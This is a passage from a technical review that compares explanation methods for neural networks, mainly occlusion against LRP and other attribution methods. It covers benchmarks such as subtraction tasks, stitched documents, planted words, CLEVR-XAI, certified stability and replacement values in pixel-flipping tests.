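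| LRP, proportional shares | 1%, 10% | 18% | 3%, −8% | 15% |

Occlusion was almost perfect on addition. On subtraction it still tracked the first number, but its correlation for the second was −69%. Only 25.4% of its relevance fell on the two numbers, compared with 99.3% for the best version of LRP and 98.3% for gradient × input. The other three versions of LRP failed both tasks. The result therefore supports the LRP rule that gives gates no relevance, not LRP as a family. Gradient × input passed both tasks without a special rule for gates, although it had done much worse than occlusion when the same researchers deleted words from film reviews.

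A network can add the numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract them it must track which came first. The effect of each number in subtraction therefore depends on what the memory cell already contains.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because every training sequence contained two numbers, so the network "gets confused" when one is missing. They call this explanation probable but did not test it. It also does not explain why most of occlusion's relevance fell on fillers, since blanking a filler leaves both numbers in place.

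The blank, (0, 0), may itself be the cause, because every pair in the training data contained one non-zero number. In the subtraction task, that number was always between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the forget gate for a pair (u, v) equals sigmoid(20(u + v) − 5). It is then above 0.99 for every training pair, so the cell keeps its content, but below 0.01 for (0, 0), so the cell loses it. Blanking a filler that comes after the first number would then erase that number from memory, and occlusion would attribute the resulting change to the filler.

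A gate of this kind could not have developed in the addition task, where the numbers were negative as often as positive. A gate that is open for fillers of both −0.5 and 0.5 must also be open for zero, because a sigmoid of a weighted sum only rises or only falls between the two. This would explain why occlusion did well on addition, though nobody has checked whether the 50 subtraction networks contained such gates.

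If they did, it would be too simple to call occlusion's map wrong, because the output would depend on the presence of the fillers, though hardly at all on their exact values. The best version of LRP could not detect this dependence because it assigns gates no relevance. Gradient × input would miss it too, since the slope of an almost fully open gate is close to zero. The correct answer in this test describes the arithmetic, while occlusion measures how the network reacts to a blank. The arithmetic is the better guide to how the network handles ordinary sequences, which never contain blanks.

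The test may also seem to favour LRP by design. Each number's relevance is supposed to be a signed share of the total, which assumes that credit is additive. Arras and colleagues also checked whether the two relevances add up to the output, which is close to LRP's principle of conservation. Two of them, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, had helped to write the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. Zhou and Shah note that any explanation method is certain to score best on a test that measures how close other maps are to its own. A test that rewards signed shares is partly like this.

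This objection is weaker for addition and subtraction than for most functions. Both are linear, and occlusion with zeros also gives signed shares for a linear function. In the example, replacing 0.5 with zero would raise the exact answer from 0.4 to 0.9, so the number's relevance is −0.5. Occlusion departed from the expected answer only because the trained networks did not compute an exact subtraction once part of the input was blank. The objection would be much stronger for a product, where occlusion gives each factor the whole output. Scoring occlusion against shares would then count its definition of relevance as an error. It also matters that three versions of LRP failed a test devised by some of LRP's own developers.

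### Stitched documents and verb agreement

A separate group at LMU Munich, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), also compared the methods, in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They checked only whether the word with the highest relevance was one that ought to matter, so their test does not depend on shares or on whether the relevances add up to anything. The group was not completely independent of LRP's developers, since it adapted their code and used their rule for gates. Because of that rule, its results again concern only the best of the four versions.

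Their first test used stitched documents. They trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and Yelp reviews into positive and negative. Then they cut the test texts into sentences, shuffled the sentences, joined them in groups of ten, and ran the networks on the results. If a network classifies a stitched text as electronics, the word that an explanation method rates most relevant should come from an electronics post.

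Poerner and colleagues preferred tests with a known answer to asking people which words matter, because people and networks may rely on different words. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network will probably learn to associate the name with that topic, and one of the explanations highlighted it in a post where the human annotator had not.

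The second test used subject-verb agreement. A network read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the verb agrees with "link" and not with the nearer noun, "editor". When the network predicted the right form, a correct explanation should identify the subject as the most relevant word.

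The first test used five kinds of network: a convolutional network, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler network with gates), and two hybrids of convolution and gates. The second test used all of these except the convolutional network. Poerner and colleagues tried two ways of removing words, which they call occlusion (setting the embedding to zero) and omission (deleting the word). They also tried windows of one, three and seven words. The results in the table are averages over the networks.

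| Explanation | Stitched reviews | Stitched newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one word | 74% | 74% | 87% |
| Occlusion, seven words | 84% | 75% | 64% |
| Omission, one word | 79% | 73% | 80% |
| Omission, seven words | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| LRP | 88% | 84% | 89% |
| DeepLIFT | 89% | 83% | 89% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Random word | 68% | 21% | 27% |

LRP and DeepLIFT scored higher than every version of occlusion and omission in all three columns, but the size of the lead varied widely. On verb agreement, LRP was on average about two percentage points ahead of single-word occlusion. The two were level on the LSTM, and occlusion was one point ahead on the GRU. On stitched reviews, single-word occlusion was six points better than picking a word at random. With the convolutional network, it scored 61%, compared with 66% for random picking and 86% for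 LRP.

Redundancy probably explains much of this, as Poerner and colleagues suggest, since a stitched review that a network classifies as positive usually contains several positive sentences. Single-word occlusion did well on the subject-verb test, where there is much less room for redundancy because a verb normally has one subject.

Larger windows helped with the reviews but hurt on verb agreement. With a seven-word window, occlusion found the subject in only 64% of cases, while always choosing the last word before the verb would have scored about 67%. A seven-word window that covers the subject also covers its neighbours, so they share the credit. Someone using occlusion would have to know how far the evidence extends before choosing the window, whereas LRP and DeepLIFT did well on both tasks without needing a window size.

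Setting a word's embedding to zero found the subject 87% of the time, compared with 80% for deleting the word. Poerner and colleagues assume that leaving a blank in the word's place disturbs the sentence's grammar less than deleting the word does.

When a network predicted the wrong verb form, the subject was no longer the right answer, so Poerner and colleagues checked whether the most relevant word was a noun that matched the predicted verb in number. If the network wrongly predicted a plural, for instance, a plural noun elsewhere in the sentence may have caused the error. LRP picked such a noun in 58% of cases on average and single-word occlusion in 47%, compared with 12% for a random word. The gap between the two methods was wider than on correct predictions, and errors are often what people most want explained.

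Poerner and colleagues computed occlusion from logits, which may have lowered its score. On the reviews, some gradient methods did better when they explained the probability instead. With the convolutional network, for example, gradient × input scored 95% from the probability and 86% from the logit. Occlusion might have improved in the same way, as it did for opposing words in the word-removal experiment, but so might LRP, which also started from the logit.

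The answers are also imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a good reason to expect a plural verb, but it is not a noun, so an explanation that picked it would get no credit. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the absolute scores should be read with caution but the comparisons between methods still hold. This is reasonable if such cases lower every method's score by about the same amount.

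LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues devised, scored highest on stitched documents. It runs the network on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. LIMSSE is therefore also a removal method, and it removes almost the entire text each time. Its success suggests that occlusion did poorly on stitched documents because it removes so little at once, not because it removes text. LIMSSE did badly on verb agreement, where the subject may be too far from the verb for a six-word snippet to show how the two are connected.

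### Planted words

Zhou and Shah controlled the evidence more tightly by planting it. They replaced the real labels on film-review sentences with random ones, so the original wording no longer gave any information about the label. They then altered the text to reveal the new label and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier could do well only by using the planted words.

There were three kinds of alteration. The first added a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", at the beginning or end. The second added a short sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" or "I like this movie." The third changed common words throughout the text. For one label, every "a", "an" or "the" became "a", every "in", "on" or "at" became "in", and every punctuation mark became a full stop. For the other label, they became "the", "on" and a comma. Similar rules covered pronouns and some verbs. "He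 was good in a dull film." would become "She are good on the dull film," under the second label's rules. These replacements affected 27% of the words on average.

The score is precision. If a text contains five planted words, precision is the fraction of the five highest-ranked words that are planted.

| Explanation | Single word added | Sentence added | Words replaced throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
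| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Direct search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Occlusion found single added words every time and tied with LIME for the best result on added sentences. On replaced words its precision was 0.40, the lowest of any method except a random order, which scored 0.27. SHAP scored 0.65. The plain gradient was also more precise than occlusion on these words, although it had scored far below occlusion on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the decision-flip tests with the original reviews.

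The pattern is consistent with redundancy. A single added word is the only evidence for its label, but in the altered sentence about the dull film, "She", "are", "on", "the" and the comma each reveal the same label. LIME and SHAP probably did better there because they delete many words at once.

An added sentence is an intermediate case. Its words are partly redundant, since "worth" and "money" may each be enough to identify "Not worth the money!". But precision counts every word of the sentence as planted, even "the", which the classifier didn't need. This may be why no method scored above 0.72.

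The same doubt applies to the replaced words. Almost every text contains a punctuation mark, so a classifier could learn to predict the label from full stops and commas alone. An explanation that marked only the punctuation would then be faithful but have low precision. The high scores of LIME and SHAP suggest that the classifier used more of the planted words than that, but the test cannot establish how many. The result shows a weakness of single-word occlusion compared with other removal methods and gradients, but Zhou and Shah did not include LRP, so we don't know how it would have done.

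Zhou and Shah also ran a version in which only the texts with one of the two labels contained planted words. Removing the planted sentence from such a text leaves an ordinary text like those with the other label, which the classifier was trained on. In the first version, every training text contained a planted sentence, so the classifier had not been trained on texts without one. Occlusion's precision on added sentences rose from 0.72 in the first version to 0.79 in the second, and the direct search's rose from 0.67 to 0.92. On replaced words, occlusion's precision stayed at 0.40. Zhou and Shah attribute the direct search's improvement to the match between the task and the measures it optimises, since the words whose removal changes the output most are now exactly the planted ones. A test can therefore favour one method over another even when the right answer is known.

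### Targets in artificial images

The right answer can also be known for images if a computer draws them, because the drawing software can record exactly which pixels belong to each object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses pictures of simple solid shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the heatmap should concentrate on the sphere. The benchmark contains 10,000 pictures, nearly 40,000 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex.

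The design avoids several problems with photographs. The background contains no clues, and the target is not always in the middle. Different questions about the same picture have different targets, so a map that marks every object scores poorly. One measure is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target. The other is how many of the k highest-ranked pixels lie on the target, where k is the number of pixels in the target. For complex questions, it is less clear which objects belong in the target. To count the objects that are the same size as a certain sphere, a network needs the sphere, the other objects of that size, and arguably the objects it has to rule out, so the benchmark provides several alternative targets for each complex question.

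CLEVR-XAI would suit a comparison of occlusion with LRP, but the original study did not include one. It tested ten explanation methods, mostly ones that use gradients or a backward pass, but not occlusion, so its published scores don't show how well occlusion works. Arras and colleagues mention occlusion only as a method related to the brute-force search that gives the best possible ranking in a pixel-flipping test.

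Occlusion might also have the same difficulty there as in the subtraction task. The benchmark and the data set it is based on leave out questions that make no sense for the picture, so a question about the tiny cyan sphere always comes with a picture that contains one. Covering the sphere would create a combination of question and picture that was new to the network, and its answer might change erratically.

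Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) did include occlusion in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, a benchmark of how well explanations work on very large images, such as tissue scans, where the evidence may occupy a tiny fraction of the picture. They generated scenes with one checkerboard square, 16 to 256 pixels wide, among squares with other patterns on a textured background. Small convolutional networks had to detect whether the checkerboard was present. A scene counted only if the network was right both with and without the checkerboard, so the output almost certainly depended on it.

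An explanation scored a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lay on the checkerboard. Danese and colleagues compared occlusion mainly with other removal methods, including RISE and their own method, WaFR. To make the comparison fair, they gave each method in the table about the same number of network runs, roughly 175 to 225 per image.

| Width of the image in pixels | Occlusion | RISE | WaFR |
|---|---|---|---|
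| 512 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Occlusion's score fell from 0.47 to almost zero as the images grew, mainly because the patches grew with them. About 200 runs are enough for a grid of 14 × 14 separate patches, each about 585 pixels across in an image 8,192 pixels wide. All pixels in a patch have the same relevance, and the benchmark breaks ties at random. Even if occlusion finds the right patch every time, a random pixel in that patch will land on a 32-pixel checkerboard only about 0.3% of the time. In a 512-pixel image, the same grid has patches about 37 pixels across, and the chance is up to 77%. The falling score therefore mostly measures how coarse the map is, and is weak evidence of whether occlusion identified the right part of the image.

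A second measure in the same study has a similar limit. It is the probability that a pixel on the checkerboard ranks above a pixel from the area around it, with ties counted as half. With occlusion's usual grid of 7 × 7 patches and a 32-pixel checkerboard, this probability fell from about 0.97 in images 256 pixels wide to exactly 0.50 in images 4,096 pixels wide. At the larger width, the checkerboard and the surrounding area fitted inside a single patch, so every pixel tied.

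Smaller patches would solve the problem but require much more computation. Covering an image 8,192 pixels wide with 32-pixel patches takes 65,537 runs, over 300 times as many as the comparison allowed. This amount of computation is a real disadvantage of occlusion when the image is large and the evidence in it is small.

WaFR's success supports this reading, because the method begins as a form of occlusion. It covers 16 large squares one at a time, divides the ones that affect the output most into quarters, covers each quarter, and continues until the squares are at most eight pixels wide. It then uses random masks to rank the rest of the image. Each time the image's width doubled, WaFR needed only about five more runs on average. Covering parts of the image was therefore an effective way to find the checkerboard, once the squares could shrink in the areas that most affected the output.

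Redundant evidence was a harder problem. In another experiment, Danese and colleagues placed two or four copies of the checkerboard in the same scene. Occlusion, RISE, WaFR and a method based on Shapley values each found between 29% and 70% of the copies, so refining the patches did not solve the problem. The study did not test LRP, which might also have missed copies because its treatment of redundant features depends on the propagation rule used.

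## Localisation, robustness, readability and speed

Occlusion's clearest disadvantage is that it is slow. Stability is a partial disadvantage, because in the worst case small changes to the input can alter occlusion maps more than LRP maps. Tests of localisation and of dependence on the model's weights show no consistent disadvantage, and the result for readability depends on the measure.

### Image grids with and without connections

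The grid pointing game, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests localisation with whole pictures instead of boxes or outlines around objects. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explains the network's score for one of those classes. The localisation score of cell i is

Lᵢ = (positive relevance in cell i) / (positive relevance in the whole grid)

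A perfect map scores 1, and a map with the same relevance everywhere scores 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, ran this test on several convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. They used only photographs the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell contained strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. Occlusion used a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8. Its maps highlighted the right cell in about half of the grids and were noisy in the rest.

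Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. One grid had two kinds of dog in opposite corners, and the occlusion map for the first dog also marked the second. The two dogs share features, so the second affected the logit for the first dog's class, but the grid test counts that relevance as a mistake.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which they knew which cells could affect the output. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification head, the last part of the network, which computes the logits, so the logits from one head could not depend on the other three photographs. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to expose methods that mark anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM marked both corners, although only one could affect the score.

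Occlusion localised almost perfectly on this version, because covering a disconnected cell does not change the output and so gives a relevance of zero. Disconnected pixels near the border can still receive a little relevance when a window covers pixels on both sides. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also passed, because the slope is zero for a disconnected pixel. Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, since the test does not measure whether the map is right inside the connected cell. Occlusion's pass follows almost entirely from the definition of the method, so it adds little evidence that the maps are good.

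An explanation method can also treat the activations of a layer partway through the network as its input. Occlusion then covers a small area of those activations instead of part of the picture. On the ordinary grid, occlusion improved at deeper layers, and at the last convolutional layer it localised about as well as Grad-CAM. That task is easier because only the classification head is left to explain, and the resulting map does not show how the earlier layers turned pixels into activations. On the disconnected grid, occlusion's score fell slightly with depth, because the window is larger relative to a small grid of activations and overlaps the borders more.

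LRP scored highest on the ordinary grid at every depth, but only with suitable rules. The best version counted only positive contributions in nearly all the convolutional layers. When Rao and colleagues used the gamma rule there instead, localisation was poor with γ at 0.01 or below and good with γ at 0.1 or above. They think the positive-only rule does well because it preserves the signs of the last layer's relevances down to the pixels. The map then depends largely on how well the last layer localises, and it leaves out negative contributions from the layers in between. The localisation score also ignores negative relevance, which suits such a rule.

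The positive-only rule can also fail the disconnected test. Suppose the connected photograph contributes 1 to a neuron, and we add contributions of 9 and −9 from the disconnected photographs. These cancel, so the network still computes the same function. The rule ignores the −9 and divides the relevance 1 to 9, so 90% goes to photographs that cannot affect the output. When Rao and colleagues modified VGG19 in this way, almost all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs. An occlusion map would not have changed, though nobody would build such a network for practical use.

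*Playing the network backward* used a simpler localisation test, which checks whether the peak of the map falls on the object. The choice of rule mattered here too, as LRP succeeded in 84% of cases with a gamma rule tuned for localisation and in 78% with an epsilon rule. LIME, which removes regions as occlusion does, succeeded in 93%. Its pixel-flipping score was still slightly worse than that of the plain gradient, so a method that reliably finds the object can rank the rest of the picture badly.

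### Guaranteed stability

Changes too small to see can alter a heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Most robustness tests try a few such changes and record the effect, which does not rule out a more damaging change that nobody tried. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for individual pixels instead. Their procedure works with any explanation method:

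1. Make 100 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute a heatmap for every copy, and label each pixel 1 if it is among the top K% of that map and 0 if it is not.
3. Certify a pixel's label if the sample shows, with 99.9% confidence, that more than 75% of all possible noisy copies would give it that label. Otherwise, leave the pixel uncertified.

A theorem from earlier work then guarantees that the certified labels stay the same under any change to the image smaller than

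R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the required share of copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of up to about 0.1 to a single value, or about 0.00026 to every value in a 224-pixel image, which is less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The guarantee is strict, but it covers only very small changes and applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the original heatmap.

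Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on five networks, using 100 images. At the input, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP, while integrated gradients and gradient × input had almost none. Occlusion did well only at the last convolutional layer. Anani and colleagues attribute RISE's advantage over occlusion to its random masks. This is plausible because a RISE value averages over hundreds of masks, while most pixels in their occlusion maps lay under only four windows.

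A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient had one of the highest shares because it produced nearly the same grid-like pattern every time, and its localisation was no better than chance. Anani and colleagues therefore repeated the grid pointing game, counting only the pixels certified as belonging to the top K%. With K at 10%, occlusion, RISE and LRP each placed nearly all of these pixels in the right cell. Occlusion's weakness was therefore the smaller number of certified pixels at the input, not their location.

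They judged RISE and LRP the best overall, since deleting the pixels certified for these two methods also lowered the network's confidence fastest at the input. They tested LRP only on the four convolutional networks, because they did not adapt it to the vision transformer. Certification also multiplies the running time of a slow method. With a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8, the 100 occlusion maps for one 224-pixel image take 73,000 runs of the network.

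### Three methods on the same two networks

Samek and colleagues compared occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Occlusion used 32-pixel patches with a stride of 16, and integrated gradients averaged five paths of five steps each.

The comparison began with pixel flipping, using simple inpainting to fill the removed pixels. All three methods did much better than a random order. Integrated gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first but then stalled. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing the 10% of pixels ranked as most important by integrated gradients eliminated most of the score, although the dog looked almost intact. The removal had created an adversarial example, an image that fools a network although a person can easily see what it shows.

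Integrated gradients correctly found pixels to which the network was very sensitive, but these did not cover the whole pattern that identified the dog. A removal test that stopped early would have ranked integrated gradients first. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion or LRP, by contrast, reduced the evidence steadily until none was left. Occlusion's large patches probably helped, because neighbouring pixels have similar relevance and tend to be removed together. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which Samek and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's simpler structure.

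They then measured readability by the file size of the compressed heatmap image, assuming that a map with less information is easier to take in. They measured speed as the number of explanations produced per second on a graphics processor.

| Measure | Network | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes | VGG-16 | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| File size in bytes | ResNet-50 | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
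| Explanations per second | VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| Explanations per second | ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |

Occlusion maps had the smallest files, but a coarse grid of patches compresses well whether or not it marks the right places. Turning every map upside down would make the maps wrong but barely change their file size, and a single patch covering the whole picture would give an even smaller file with no information about location. Occlusion's file size was also almost the same for both networks, which suggests that it mainly reflects the patch grid. Samek and colleagues put "interpretable" in quotation marks when they describe this result, and they note that an occlusion map shows roughly where the evidence is but not which details matter.

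Sparseness, another common measure of readability, can favour the opposite method. It measures how far the relevance is concentrated in a few pixels. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the example of an aerial image almost entirely of forest. The occlusion map marked the forest evenly and scored 0.08, while the LRP map marked one small area and scored 0.47. They consider the occlusion map easy to read, which is fair, and the LRP map misleading, which assumes that the network relied on the whole forest. An even occlusion map does not establish this, because if every part of the forest looks alike, covering any one part will have a similarly small effect.

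Conservation can also make LRP maps harder to read. In another image, a network gave similar scores to farmland, which filled most of the picture, and to urban land, which filled a small part. LRP distributed about the same total relevance for each class, so single pixels reached 0.18 for urban land but only 0.02 for farmland. On a shared colour scale, the farmland would look almost irrelevant to the farmland class.

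File size and sparseness do not measure whether people learn anything from a map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared several methods, including occlusion, by how useful their heatmaps were in practice. Heatmaps helped on two datasets, but no method helped on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Scores on deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted usefulness poorly.

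The differences in speed are easier to interpret. An LRP map takes about three times as long as one ordinary run of the network. At the speeds measured on VGG-16, explaining a million images would take 82 minutes with LRP and nearly five days with occlusion.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured an even larger gap in a newer benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Occlusion took an average of 11 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 seconds and RISE 0.7 seconds. AttnLRP took 0.06 seconds, though only one of their eight networks supported it. At 11 seconds each, a million occlusion maps would take about 127 days. The ratio depends on the stride and on how many covered images the hardware processes at once, but no reasonable setting would make occlusion as fast as a single backward pass.

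### Ten measures on satellite and aerial images

Klotz and colleagues also compared five explanation methods on ten measures. They trained ResNets to recognise types of land in three collections of satellite and aerial images, and scored the explanations on 1,024 images from each collection. Occlusion used black windows 50 pixels wide, each covering 17% of a 120-pixel image. LRP used the gamma rule in the first third of the network, the epsilon rule in the middle and the basic rule at the end. The table averages the results over the three collections, and higher is better in every row.

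| Measure | Occlusion | LRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: relevance matches the fall in the output | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Faithfulness: output falls as top regions are removed | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Robustness: average change | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Robustness: worst change | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Localisation: share of top pixels in the right area | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Localisation: share of the right area among top pixels | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
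| Readability: sparseness | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Readability: low entropy | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Difference between maps for two classes | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Change when the weights are random | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Occlusion scored highest on the first faithfulness measure, which resembles its own procedure, and was level with LRP on the second. The localisation scores differ little between methods, and some are close to those of a random map. One land type often fills most of a picture, so a random pixel has a good chance of being in the right area.

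The two readability measures rank the methods in opposite order. LRP scored higher on sparseness in all three collections, and occlusion scored higher on entropy in all three. Both are meant to measure how simple a map is, so either method could have looked more readable if only one measure had been reported.

Robustness is occlusion's clearest weakness. Its average score was better than LRP's, but its worst-case score was much lower, and on the aerial photographs it was only 0.43, compared with 0.78 for a random map. These results would fit maps that usually change little but occasionally change a lot, though the two measures also scale the changes differently. The average measure is less informative, because a random map beat both methods on it.

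Klotz and colleagues tested the measures themselves using Hedström and colleagues' procedure. A good measure should give similar scores after a minor disturbance and different scores after a disruptive one. Worst-case robustness scored highest, at 0.79 out of 1. The faithfulness measure on which occlusion led scored 0.56, and the two localisation measures scored about 0.5. The measure on which occlusion did worst was therefore also the most reliable, at least in the sense of being consistent, though a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing.

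#### Random weights

In a table of published results, Sarpong and Commey list the gradient, DeepLIFT and LRP with the epsilon rule as methods whose maps change, as they should, when random numbers replace the network's weights. They list no result for the removal methods LIME and RISE. Removal methods may have received less attention because they seem certain to pass this test. An occlusion map depends only on the network's outputs, which random weights alter completely. But the map could keep some trace of the picture, because covering a bright object with black changes the input more than covering a dark one does, and even a random network may respond to that difference.

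The last row of the table comes from a test of this kind. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

Complexity here is the entropy of the map's histogram, which records how many pixels have each level of relevance. Occlusion averaged 0.34, LRP 0.31 and DeepLIFT 0.61. A random map, which does not depend on the weights, scored 0.26, so neither occlusion nor LRP did well. But the histogram does not record position, so if random weights moved all the relevance from a lake to a road without changing its values, the measure would register no change. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that either method ignores what the network has learned, and they give no reason to prefer LRP.

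The row above it compares the maps for two different classes, with the trained weights left in place. Occlusion's maps differed far more than LRP's, with an average score of 0.76 against 0.25. This favours occlusion, since a map that looks the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose one of them. Some similarity may be correct, as when a network uses the sea as evidence for both "sea" and "ship". Random maps scored 0.97 because they have nothing in common, so a high score does not prove that the differences are meaningful.

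### Occlusion and AttnLRP on a vision transformer

The networks in these comparisons were mostly convolutional. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers of different designs, using 1,000 photographs. AttnLRP worked only on ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. It has no rules for the kinds of attention in the other six transformers, and ResNet-50 has no attention. Occlusion ran on all eight networks without adaptation.

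On ViT-B/16, the peak of the AttnLRP map fell inside a box around the object in 83% of images, compared with 76% for occlusion and about 60% for a random point. After small changes to the image, the largest change in the map averaged 0.93 for AttnLRP, 1.00 for occlusion and only 0.19 for RISE, where lower means more stable. AttnLRP's map was also sparser, but Nishankar and colleagues warn against comparing sparseness between maps of different resolution. AttnLRP was somewhat ahead of occlusion, though the gap in stability is much narrower than the worst-case gap between occlusion and LRP on the satellite and aerial images.

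Their main faithfulness measure, a correlation test like the one for sensitivity-n, did not distinguish between the methods. Every method scored between −0.07 and 0.09 on every network, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. On a second faithfulness measure, occlusion scored 0.08 and AttnLRP −0.03 on ViT-B/16, but occlusion's score ranged from −0.05 to 0.23 across the eight networks.

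Occlusion's localisation varied widely too. The peak of its map fell inside the object's bounding box in 66% of images on one transformer and in 96% on another, where it had the best score of any method tested. This test is easy to pass, because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. On some networks, Grad-CAM scored 100%, but only 51% to 60% of its relevance lay within the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues did not measure this share for occlusion or AttnLRP. They also ignored the sign of the relevance, so strong evidence against the class counted as a miss if it lay outside the box.

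The methods ranked quite differently on localisation from one network to another. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger of two transformers with simplified attention. Occlusion's rank on one network is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another, even with the same test, photographs and settings.

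## How replacement values sway removal tests, and attempts to repair them

Like occlusion, a removal test has to replace each feature with something, so the network's reaction to the replacement can distort the test too. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a network that detected farmland in an aerial photograph with a probability of 90%. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the probability rose to 99%. In a removal test, this rise would count against a heatmap that had correctly ranked the farmland first.

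### One test in forty versions

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran pixel flipping on 100 photographs in 40 different versions. They combined two ResNet-50 networks, which had the same design but different training, with four numbers of regions per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and five replacements:

- the average colour of the dataset
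- the same region of a random training image
- one flat colour taken from the image itself
- classical inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- new content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator

They used each version to rank LRP, integrated gradients, several other gradient methods and a random order. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most influential regions were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first. The table shows how the ranks of three of the methods varied.

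| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | most influential | integrated gradients | LRP | absolute gradient |
| Training images | least influential | LRP | absolute gradient | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | most influential | LRP | absolute gradient | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | least influential | integrated gradients | LRP | absolute gradient |

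Integrated gradients came first in two of these four tests and last in the other two, although the explanations did not change.

To find out which versions to trust, Blücher and colleagues tested each replacement without using an explanation. They removed regions in random order, recorded the network's confidence in its original class after each step, and averaged over all the steps to get a reliability score, R, between 0 and 1. A low R means that confidence drops sharply whichever regions are removed, which suggests that the replacement itself is disturbing the network.

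Blücher and colleagues found that R depended most on the replacement, which accounted for a variation of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of regions, 0.06 for the network and 0.04 for the shape of the regions. Replacements from the diffusion model gave the highest R. Regions from other training images gave a low R even though they were real photographs, probably because their content didn't fit the rest of the picture. Flat colours worked better with a few large regions, and inpainting worked better with many small ones.

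How artificial a picture looks to a person was a poor guide to how a network would respond to it. The older ResNet-50's confidence quickly collapsed when flat patches of average colour covered parts of an image, but the newer one still recognised heavily covered images. Its training had included many artificially altered pictures, and it had apparently learned from them to ignore blank areas. A replacement that gives reliable results for one network can therefore give misleading results for another of the same design.

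A high R can also mean that a generator has restored the evidence, like the inpainted dog's face mentioned earlier, and R alone does not distinguish this from a neutral replacement. Blücher and colleagues have some evidence against such restoration by the diffusion model. In a vision transformer, where they could delete patches outright, deletion and diffusion gave similar values of R and similar activity inside the network.

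### Subtracting one curve from the other

R also limits how much a removal test can reveal. Let A_most be the area under the output curve when the most influential regions go first, and A_least the area when the least influential go first. A good explanation has a small A_most and a large A_least. Its improvements over a random order are

R − A_most and A_least − R

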